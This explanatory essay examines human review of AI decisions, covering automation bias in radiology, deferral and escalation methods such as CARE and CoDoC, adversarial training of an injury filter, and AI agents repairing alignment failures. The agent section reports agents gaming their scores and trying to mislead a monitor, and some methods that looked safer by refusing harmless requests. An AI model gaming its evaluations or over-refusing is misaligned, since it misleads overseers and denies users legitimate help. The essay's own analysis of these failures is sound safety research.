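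*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) suggests how both effects can occur together. With AI support, radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI marks the right areas, but any cancer it fails to mark is in the part they look at less.

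Experience seems to help, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in brain arteries. False alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But that experiment tested false alarms, and the experienced British readers had much more trouble with cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

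### Ways to reduce automation bias

One precaution is to have radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the AI's scores before forming an opinion but its marks only afterwards, and the trial had no comparison group to show whether delaying the marks helped. In 2025, the visual search team was running further experiments that compared showing the AI's output as soon as a scan opens with showing it only on request, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

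A stronger version hides the AI's result from the two radiologists who first read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study of this approach, called ScreenTrustCAD. Any scan that the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In the study, this worked better than conventional reading. This approach protects the initial readings from automation bias, but it loses most of the saving in work because every scan still has two readers.

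Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His team's experiment tested none of these. Showing radiologists the AI's confidence could also mislead them if the AI is confident but wrong about a rare kind of tumour.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study, tested whether it helps to shape radiologists' attitudes to the AI beforehand. It found no significant difference among four groups who received different kinds of preparation. A pilot could easily miss a modest benefit, but this one gives no reason to rely on warnings or encouragement.

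Designers can also lower the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, though it then raises more false alarms. The British researchers favour this because their readers were better at dismissing false alarms than at finding unmarked cancers. But the readers' median reading time rose from 25 seconds for scans with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers did not test a lower threshold, and readers who see many more false alarms may start to ignore correct marks too.

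## Escalating uncertain decisions while learning from reviewers

The MASAI trial used one version of its program and one cut-off throughout, so the radiologists' decisions never changed which scans got a second reader. A system could instead learn from each reviewer's answer and need fewer reviews later. But learning changes the model, so if engineers chose a confidence threshold by testing the old model, the new one may make more mistakes above it. They can set aside some of the reviewers' answers to retest the threshold, but each answer takes reviewers effort, and engineers can't also train the model on the answers they set aside.

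In *Careful Judge* (October 2026), Zhang, Luo and colleagues at MIT, NVIDIA and Stanford propose calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation (CARE), a method that uses the same answers for both purposes.

### When a review is worth its cost

Escalation means passing a decision from the machine to a human reviewer. It is worthwhile when the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of a human error:

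p × C > r + q × C

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer is wrong, C is the cost of a wrong decision and r is the cost of a review.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000, a review costs 5 and the reviewer is wrong 0.5% of the time. Escalating then costs 10 on average, 5 for the review and 5 for the reviewer's expected errors. If the machine has a 2% chance of being wrong, its decision has an expected cost of 20, so the case should go to the reviewer. If the chance is 0.8%, the expected cost is 8 and the machine should decide. The break-even point is the reviewer's error rate plus the review cost divided by the cost of a wrong decision, which is 0.5% + 5 ÷ 1,000 = 1%.

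The machine's uncertainty alone does not justify escalating a case. Consider a wrong decision that costs 1,000 and a review that costs 5. If the case is so ambiguous that the machine and the reviewer would each be wrong 2% of the time, escalating has an expected cost of 25, compared with 20 for accepting the machine's decision. Higher stakes favour review, but only when the reviewer is more accurate than the machine. If a wrong decision costs 100,000 and the reviewer is wrong 0.5% of the time, escalating is worthwhile only when the machine's chance of error exceeds 0.505%.

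Designers need p and q for each case to apply the rule. The model's confidence is a poor guide to p on unfamiliar inputs, and it contains no direct information about q.

### Earlier work on learning to defer

Madras and colleagues introduced the problem of "learning to defer", according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains two functions, one that predicts the answer and one that decides whether the model or the expert should handle the case. The training counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest, so the model can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

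A computer can't easily minimise a count of errors, because small adjustments to a model usually leave the count unchanged, so it minimises a smooth substitute instead. Mozannar and Sontag found a substitute that is consistent, meaning that minimising it gives the same decisions as minimising the real errors, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* covers later work on several experts with different costs and on guarantees for restricted families of models.

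*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that an expert can outperform even the best possible model, because the expert may know things that are missing from the model's input. For example, a radiologist might know that a patient has had surgery.

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic program, because of regulation or because another company owns it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, which doesn't require retraining because it needs only the program's confidence score. CoDoC learns from past cases that include the score, the clinician's opinion and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test. It compares how well the program and the clinicians did in each range of scores, and sends new cases to clinicians in the ranges where they did better. It smooths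 these estimates, which helped most when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the breast-screening records of 25,856 British women. Compared with the usual two readers, it raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% with similar sensitivity, and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but these specificities imply that the false-positive rate fell by about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1%.

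In a tuberculosis study from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial programs but not the two best. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues chose its rules using the test cases themselves, those two barely improved. Their scores did not pick out a group of cases that the radiologists judged better than the programs did. In that situation, the decision rule favours the machine even when the machine is uncertain.

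*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognising early liver scarring. Combining them cut the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

The clinicians in the CoDoC study had read their cases years earlier, in ordinary working conditions, so the results can't show how they would perform if they saw only the cases that were difficult for a program. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the medical setting as hypothetical. CoDoC's rules also stay fixed after tuning, whereas CARE keeps learning while in use.

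### Choosing a threshold with held-out cases

In CARE, calibration means setting the confidence threshold by testing the model on labelled cases it was not trained on. A model usually does better on its training cases, so testing on those would make the threshold too lenient.

In a simple example with invented numbers, engineers have 1,000 held-out cases and want at most 5% of all final decisions to be wrong.

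| Confidence threshold | Cases the model decides | Mistakes | Share of all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 48 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 800 | 60 | 6.0% |

A threshold of 0.80 meets the target. To allow for chance, the engineers can count the next case as a mistake too, which gives 49 ÷ 1,001 = 4.9%. At this threshold, the model decides 750 cases and people review 250.

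The 5% is a share of all cases and counts the reviewed ones as free of error. The model is wrong on 6.4% of the 750 cases it decides alone.

This simple method works only if the held-out cases resemble future cases. Once the system is in service, reviewers mostly see cases that were hard for the model, so their answers are a biased sample. CARE corrects for this by weighting each labelled case. In the simplest form, the weight is one divided by the chance that the system would select the case for review. A case with a 20% chance gets a weight of 5, and one with an 80% chance gets 1.25.

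To keep up with changes in the model, CARE keeps several copies of it, between 5 and 24 in the experiments. It trains each copy without one group of labelled cases, then tests the copy on that group. Between full recalibrations, the copies learn from the same new answers as the main model. The threshold rises when the copies disagree.

Reusing answers this way requires a stricter threshold. CARE gives a held-out case a score of zero if the model is right and a score equal to the model's confidence if it is wrong. For a 5% target, the basic threshold must be high enough to cover 97.5% of these scores by weight. In the example above, the threshold would be close to 0.90 instead of 0.80.

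The proof shows why the margin is half the target. The held-out cases and the new case can be pictured as players in a round-robin tournament, where the case with the more confident mistake wins each match. On average, the members of a group containing 5% of the players can beat at most the other 95% and half of their own group, which is 97.5% of the field. So no more than 5% of the players can each beat 97.5% of the field. The system accepts a wrong answer only when the new case is one of these players, and after weighting, the chance of that is at most 5%.

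### What CARE guarantees

At every step, the chance that the final decision differs from the correct human answer is at most ε, the error target the user chose. This limit holds for any AI model, however inaccurate, because the system sends more cases to people when the model is worse. The chance is averaged over everything that could have happened up to that point, so with a 5% target, a particular batch of 100 decisions can still contain more than five errors.

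Zhang and colleagues assume that cases are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change. A new type of vehicle on the road or a new scanner in a hospital would break this assumption.

They also assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers handled 27% of the cases and were wrong on 5% of those, their mistakes would add about 1.3 percentage points to the error rate. Real reviewers can do much worse. In one study, physicians missed 45% of the errors that researchers had planted in radiotherapy plans. CARE would also train and calibrate on reviewers' wrong answers, so calibration could not detect them.

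Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of CARE than the one in the theory. The full design has a separate rule that sends some cases to people only to improve the model, including cases the model is confident about. The experiments used only the safety threshold and approximated some of the weights. After a strict start, people therefore saw no cases above the threshold, so CARE could not learn from its confident mistakes. The measured error rates are better evidence for this version than the theorem is.

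### How one answer corrects similar cases

An AI model that misjudges a pedestrian at one junction may make the same mistake at similar junctions. CARE's correction module learns these patterns with a Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model as kriging, which Lepird and Smith used for ACAS X. The module predicts the gap between the AI's answer and the reviewer's. Part of the correction applies to all cases, and part only to cases that resemble ones people have reviewed.

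The module first converts the AI's probability, p, to an unbounded scale with a function g, and then adds its estimated correction, m. If v is the uncertainty of that estimate, expressed as a variance, one version of the formula is

corrected probability = Φ((g(p) + m) ÷ √(1 + v))

where Φ converts the result back to a probability. A large v moves the answer towards 50%, which lowers the model's confidence and makes escalation more likely.

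Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability of danger for several driving scenes, and the module has no feedback yet, with m = 0 and v = 1. The corrected probability is 36%. When a reviewer marks one scene as dangerous, the probability rises to 57% for an identical scene and to 46% for one with a correlation of 0.5, and stays at 36% for an unrelated one. CARE would probably still escalate all of these scenes, but further answers from reviewers would reduce its uncertainty.

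The result depends on how engineers measure similarity. If two scenes look alike in the chosen features but differ in the detail that matters, a correct answer for one will worsen the prediction for the other.

### Results on four datasets

No live reviewers took part in the experiments. When CARE escalated a case, the computer looked up a stored answer.

| Dataset | Decision | Source of the "human" answer | Cases | Error targets |
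|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Will a car come within one second of a collision? | A more detailed simulation | 10,000 | 1% to 10% |
| HateBench | Is a chatbot's text hateful? | Recorded human labels | 7,054 | 1% to 10% |
| iSafetyBench | Does a video show a workplace hazard? | Published category labels | 1,100 | 2.5% to 10% |
| ASIMOV | Should a robot carry out an instruction at once? | Published reference answers, some by people | 1,437 | 5% to 20% |

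The main baseline, selective escalation, sets a threshold on the AI's original confidence and does not correct its answers. A second baseline, prediction-powered inference, learns a simple linear correction but never escalates. A third combines the two, splitting the labelled cases between them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a fixed version of CARE that stops learning after an initial set of reviews.

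The next table shows the share of cases each method sent for review at a 5% error target. The HateBench row is for Perspective, one of eight hate-speech detectors tested.

| Dataset | Selective escalation | Fixed CARE | Full CARE | Final errors with full CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 50.3% | 45.8% | 26.6% | 4.36% |
| HateBench | 54.0% | 28.3% | 21.5% | 3.71% |
| iSafetyBench | 57.1% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 3.79% |
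| ASIMOV | 90.5% | 60.3% | 50.8% | 4.76% |

On nuPlan, most of the saving came from continuing to learn. The share of cases needing review fell from 43.8% in the first 1,000 to 25.6% in the last 1,000. On the other three datasets, the fixed version achieved most of the saving, so the better correction and the reuse of labels probably mattered more there.

CARE was also less affected by an overconfident model than selective escalation was. On iSafetyBench, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's stated confidence in its answer with confidence calculated from its predicted probability. At a 2.5% target, using stated confidence, which was less reliable, raised the share of cases reviewed by 28 percentage points with selective escalation but hardly changed it with CARE.

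Zhang and colleagues summarise CARE's reduction in human queries as 25% to 81% relative to the baselines, but the reduction was smaller on nuPlan with a 1% target. There, CARE still sent 74.6% of cases for review, only about 14% fewer than the combined baseline. Strict targets leave less room to reduce queries, and a safety-critical system would usually need a target far below 1%.

Some of the reduction in reviews also comes from making more of the permitted errors. In the nuPlan comparison with a 5% target, CARE had an error rate of 4.36% and selective escalation had 3.20%. With a 3% target, CARE had an error rate of 3.00% and sent 37.7% of cases for review. That is a slightly lower error rate than selective escalation had with the 5% target, with 25% fewer reviews. When both methods had the 5% target, CARE needed 47% fewer.

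The baselines also needed a fixed set of reviews at the start, and the savings depend on the size of this set. On nuPlan, reducing it from 20% of the cases to 10% cut the total for selective escalation from 50.3% to 44.2%. Zhang and colleagues did not report sizes below 10%, which might have reduced the total further.

CARE's average error rate stayed below the target in most tests but slightly exceeded it in a few, such as 1.02% for Perspective at a 1% target. At a 5% target, the average rates for all eight hate-speech detectors ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%. The rates above target could be due to chance or to the approximations.

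The experiments therefore provide good evidence that CARE needs fewer labels than these baselines, but no evidence about how much time reviewers would save or how well they would judge a stream of difficult cases.

### Giving one expert label to a whole group

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (February 2026) propose a more direct way to save experts' time when correcting reward models, which are programs that score how well an AI system behaves. Automated tests look for cases that the reward model scores wrongly, and a program groups the suspected flaws by similarity. An expert reviews and labels selected cases, and the program applies each label to similar ones. Further automated tests check the repair before an expert approves it.

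Malomgré and Simoens illustrate the idea with a toy example but report no experiment on whether it saves time or improves safety. Their method groups cases using a measure of similarity. The ACAS X team also had a program search for more examples of a fault, but people wrote its description.

If an expert mislabels one case in a group of 500, the program may therefore copy the mistake to the other 499. Even a correct label can do harm if the group contains two different situations. Koopman's two stop signs, one on a fixed pole and one in a road worker's hand, could easily end up in the same group. If an expert correctly says that a car may drive on from the fixed sign once the pedestrian has crossed, copying that label to the hand-held sign would send the car into the roadworks.

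The automated checks include tests against known good behaviour, but these would catch the mistake only if someone had already added a scene like the roadworks. A more reliable precaution is for experts to check random members of a group before the program copies the label. If 10% of the group needs a different label, checking 20 members gives an 88% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 1% does, the chance is 18%.

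### When the average hides a rare group

CARE's target can hold even if the system fails every time in a rare situation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 driving decisions involve a stopped school bus, and the model confidently makes the wrong decision to drive past each time. If the final decisions are also wrong in 3% of the other 9,900 cases, there are 397 errors, or just under 4%, so the system still meets its 5% target. Because the model is confident, the tested version of CARE would not send the school bus cases to a reviewer, so the errors could continue.

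The guarantee also treats all errors as equally bad. CARE's error rate counts a missed collision and a false alarm as one mistake each, whereas the decision rule at the start of this section would allow a larger penalty for the missed collision.

Sending low-confidence cases to people can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines models that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Declining usually raised average accuracy on the remaining cases, but sometimes widened the gap between groups. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases in a small group right, but has low confidence in most of those answers and high confidence in most of its mistakes. A threshold might leave 20 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 60% to 40%. Jones and colleagues found that the method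 could work well if the model was equally accurate across groups before it declined any cases.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem by dividing nuPlan into six regions. In the two where the AI predicted a collision within a second, it was wrong about 37% of the time before correction. CARE's correction reduced this to about 14%, and people reviewed roughly half the cases. After review, the average error rate was between 3.0% and 4.5% in every region, below the 5% target. With selective escalation, the error rate exceeded the target in both regions where the AI predicted no collision at all.

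This is encouraging because CARE had no separate target for each region. However, the highest remaining error rates, 3.9% and 4.5%, were in the two regions where the AI predicted no collision, and people reviewed only 10% to 12% of those cases. The smallest region had just 53 test scenarios, so its 3.0% error rate represents fewer than two errors on average.

CoDoC also adapted to some groups without information about them. The program raised more false alarms than the human reader for women over 70, and CoDoC sent more of these women's scans to a reader. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the combination still did not beat the reader working alone.

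Engineers could set a separate threshold for each important group, but they would first have to identify each group and collect enough labelled cases. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a group is below 5%, they would need about 60 cases without a mistake. If the group accounts for one case in 10,000, they would have to search through about 600,000 cases to find that many.

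## A text filter trained against failures that people and models find

Searching hundreds of thousands of ordinary cases for a few rare failures is slow, so engineers sometimes ask people to write cases that the system gets wrong. They train the system on those cases, ask people to find failures in the new version, and repeat. This process is called adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a program that continues stories.

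The program had to avoid any sentence in which a character was injured. These fictional injuries, which harm nobody, stood in for catastrophic actions by a more powerful AI system. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training.

### Three rounds of attack

A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. If the estimate was above a threshold, the filter rejected the sentence and the first model wrote another, up to 100 times. The error that mattered was accepting a sentence that introduced an injury but scored below the threshold.

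Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of them with injuries. They then added the results of three rounds of attack:

- Contractors wrote passages that they thought described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- Another language model, GPT-3, reworded these passages. The team kept 12,514 versions that the classifier still accepted.
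- Contractors rewrote passages with software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 examples.

People labelled every example before the classifier trained on it. They judged only 46% of the first set and 21% of the reworded passages to be injurious, so without their labels the classifier would have learned from many mislabelled examples. The team removed an ordinary example for each one it added, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

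The team set the threshold by having contractors compare filtered and unfiltered story continuations and pick the better one. A 50% preference rate for the filtered text would mean no loss of quality. The team used the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. That threshold was about 0.2%, so the filter rejected any sentence to which the classifier assigned a higher probability of injury.

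The filter's strict threshold made it reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly matters when the program can write another sentence, but a breast screening programme could not recall a quarter of healthy women. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the filter's reliability to the strict threshold and were unsure whether it would work for other kinds of text.

### Harder to find, but not clearly rarer

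| Measure | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 accepted sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The time to find a failure roughly doubled. The number of injuries the filter missed on ordinary text fell from 3.0 to 2.2, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6.

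The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Time to failure depends on how fast contractors try to fool the filter and how often they succeed. At 60 attempts an hour and a 5% success rate, a contractor finds a failure every 20 minutes on average. The failure rate in normal use depends on what the story program writes. Training can make the contractors' tricks work half as often without changing how the filter handles the sentences that cause failures in ordinary stories.

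Suppose the filter fails on 30 of a million ordinary sentences, of which 29 describe an injury in unusual words and one resembles the contractors' rewrites. If training fixes only failures that resemble the rewrites, contractors will need much longer to find a failure, but the number in ordinary use will fall only from 30 to 29.

The experiment doesn't rule out a real fall in the failure rate, because two misses are too few to compare. The test contained 100,033 passages, but the team would have needed about 2.3 million for each version of the filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate.

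The right measure depends on the source of the danger. If people will deliberately try to defeat a filter, the time they need is relevant, although 44 minutes would not stop a determined attacker. For accidents in normal use, designers need the failure rate.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, propose a cheaper way to estimate that rate for a given request. They make an unsafe copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by

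weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy

Suppose 5 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original is 100 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 5 × 0.01 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one. The method needs a reliable way to recognise harm, and it will underestimate the risk if the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces.

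### What the Redwood team said later

Four months after the paper, Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor removed the worst failures. A colleague using the team's software took about 40 minutes to write a passage that contained an explicit violent death but scored below the classifier's threshold, with a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

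Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have stopped each tactic from working and forced contractors to find new ones.

The instructions were also at fault. The team had asked contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so most of them wrote borderline cases in which the injury was only implied. An optimiser with an incomplete objective behaves the same way. Rewarding the contractors for describing severe injuries would probably have produced better training examples.

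Ziegler thought a larger model would have made fewer mistakes, since the classifier often failed just because it didn't understand the text. But using one would have taught the team little about the failures it cared about most, in which a capable system understands what it is doing and does it anyway. He did not see the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have given a better result.

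### Handing the search to AI agents

The Redwood team had also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but this didn't work well, partly because no program could reliably check whether a passage was injurious. For many other kinds of failure, researchers have since built public tests that a computer can score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used such tests to let AI agents do the repairs. Chen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The paper appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, with "Well-characterized", is more accurate because the agents worked only on failures that already had tests.

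| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something under pressure that it otherwise treats as false |
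| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, wrote a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and saw the scores before trying again. They could change the training method and the data, but not the tests. They also could not use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A monitoring program, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for each method before it ran.

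Each failure had three to five tests with a maximum score of 1. For each test, the score was

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests, which falls sharply if one share is low. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17, and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero. This discourages agents from neglecting a whole test, but not from neglecting rare questions within it, because each test score is still usually an average.

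According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also outperformed the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents conversations to provoke the failure and an AI judge grades the replies from 1 (safest) to 10. On prompt injection, the average grade fell from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the possible improvement. The best method had closed 82% of the gap on the tests the agents were optimising, so much of the gain on deception did not carry over to new situations.

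Using several tests seems to have been essential. When agents optimised a single prompt injection test, they closed 71% of its gap. On two other tests of the same failure, they closed 2% of the gap on one and did 12% worse than no training on the other. Redwood's classifier may have had the same problem, since it improved most against the kind of attack it had trained on.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

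For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents submitted about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the best of 150 also favours methods with lucky scores. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error of about five points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high.

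On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the human average includes every proposal rather than only the best. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human proposal at roughly 60% to 70%.

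The cost difference is more convincing. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the training hardware, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 8.6 hours would cost about $170, compared with up to $1,200 for one idea from a researcher. A fairer test would let researchers see their scores and revise their ideas over several days.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and found that these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read papers by human researchers, so even those that chose their own direction could draw on human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. The best human and machine methods for deception were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

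### Choosing what to repair

If agents can propose and test repairs this cheaply, people's time is better spent deciding which failures to work on. The study's design excluded rare failures, because Chen and colleagues used a test only if the untrained model scored below 0.9. On a pass-or-fail test, that means failing more than one case in ten. Redwood's classifier missed fewer than one injury in a thousand, so its failures would have been too rare to include.

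The tests averaged about 200 examples each. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases would have about a 2% chance of appearing in a test of that size, and if it didn't appear, the agents would have no reason to repair it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, and suggest training models to predict them. Until that works, people will have to find these failures through incidents, expert review or stress testing.

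### Checking the scores

Before accepting a test, the team read about 25 of its examples and 25 of the model's replies. This would usually reveal a badly broken test, but if 5% of the labels were wrong, the team would have a 28% chance of seeing no errors in 25 examples. An agent that optimises for days against wrong labels may learn to reproduce them.

The agents also tried to cheat. The monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor noticed, and the monitor used the same model as the agents.

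In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also worry about honest mistakes. They argue that hard-to-judge research may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues first replied that here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They later replaced this with a more careful statement about tests chosen in advance, which was sensible because fallible people chose the tests.

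An earlier Anthropic experiment shows why a method that scores well in one setting needs testing in others. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap between a weak and a strong model, compared with 23% for two people. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, the improvement was half a point and could have been chance.

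Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, for which a weaker model designed the training data. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, and the released version reached 72%. However, the agent had been optimising its Petri audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

### Noticing side effects

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The check used only 200 to 300 questions per subject, so it could miss a drop as large as 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported models passed, although instruction-following got worse in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

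Any one of the drops could have been chance, but ten out of ten would happen by chance only about 1 time in 1,000 if the results were independent. They weren't fully independent, because some of the runs started from the same model, but a person looking at all ten together would still suspect a real decline.

Another side effect is that the model refuses harmless requests, which is an easy way to look safer. In one experiment on jailbreaks, some methods scored well but cut the model's compliance with harmless requests to as low as 6%. The team rejected these methods because it had set a minimum of 58%.

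The same thing happened when agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring method reached 48 on the combined safety score, but the team rejected it because it made the model refuse too much. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods the team rejected, 69 failed the check on refusals. People had to think of that check before the search began, and without it the agents would have delivered the method that scored 48.

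## Chatbots and mental-health emergencies: clinicians and automated graders

Chen and colleagues' agents could repair only failures that already had tests. When a chatbot talks with someone who is thinking about suicide or losing touch with reality, people first have to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners.

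The work covered suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. People with psychosis may hear voices or have delusions, while those with mania have abnormally high energy and often poor judgement.

### What clinicians count as a good answer

OpenAI wrote detailed guides that describe the signs of each problem and give good and bad answers. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier tried to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like, so this guide partly reverses that aim.

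In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the user's fear but tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers ways to calm down and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line.

Clinicians also wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers and rated the safety of answers from different models. OpenAI uses the guides to train the model and to score it. If a guide omits a harm, neither the training nor the scoring covers it, so someone also has to read conversations without relying on the guide.

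### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI estimated how many users show each kind of sign in a given week. The last column is based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, and some people are counted in more than one row.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
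| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

An automated detector flags some users who have no such signs and misses others who do. If engineers know both error rates, they can correct the count:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the detector's sensitivity. Suppose a detector flags 0.07% of 800 million users for psychosis or mania. The true number could be any of these:

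| False-positive rate | True number if it detects 80% of cases | True number if it detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 0.01% | 600,000 | 960,000 |
| 0.03% | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| 0.05% | 200,000 | 320,000 |
| 0.07% | 0 | 0 |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% correctly clears 99.95% of unaffected users, yet most of the people it flags would be unaffected. False positives can also build up over a week. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, it has a 0.03% chance of wrongly flagging a user who sends 30 messages that week.

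OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. It does not say whether it has corrected them for false positives, so 560,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

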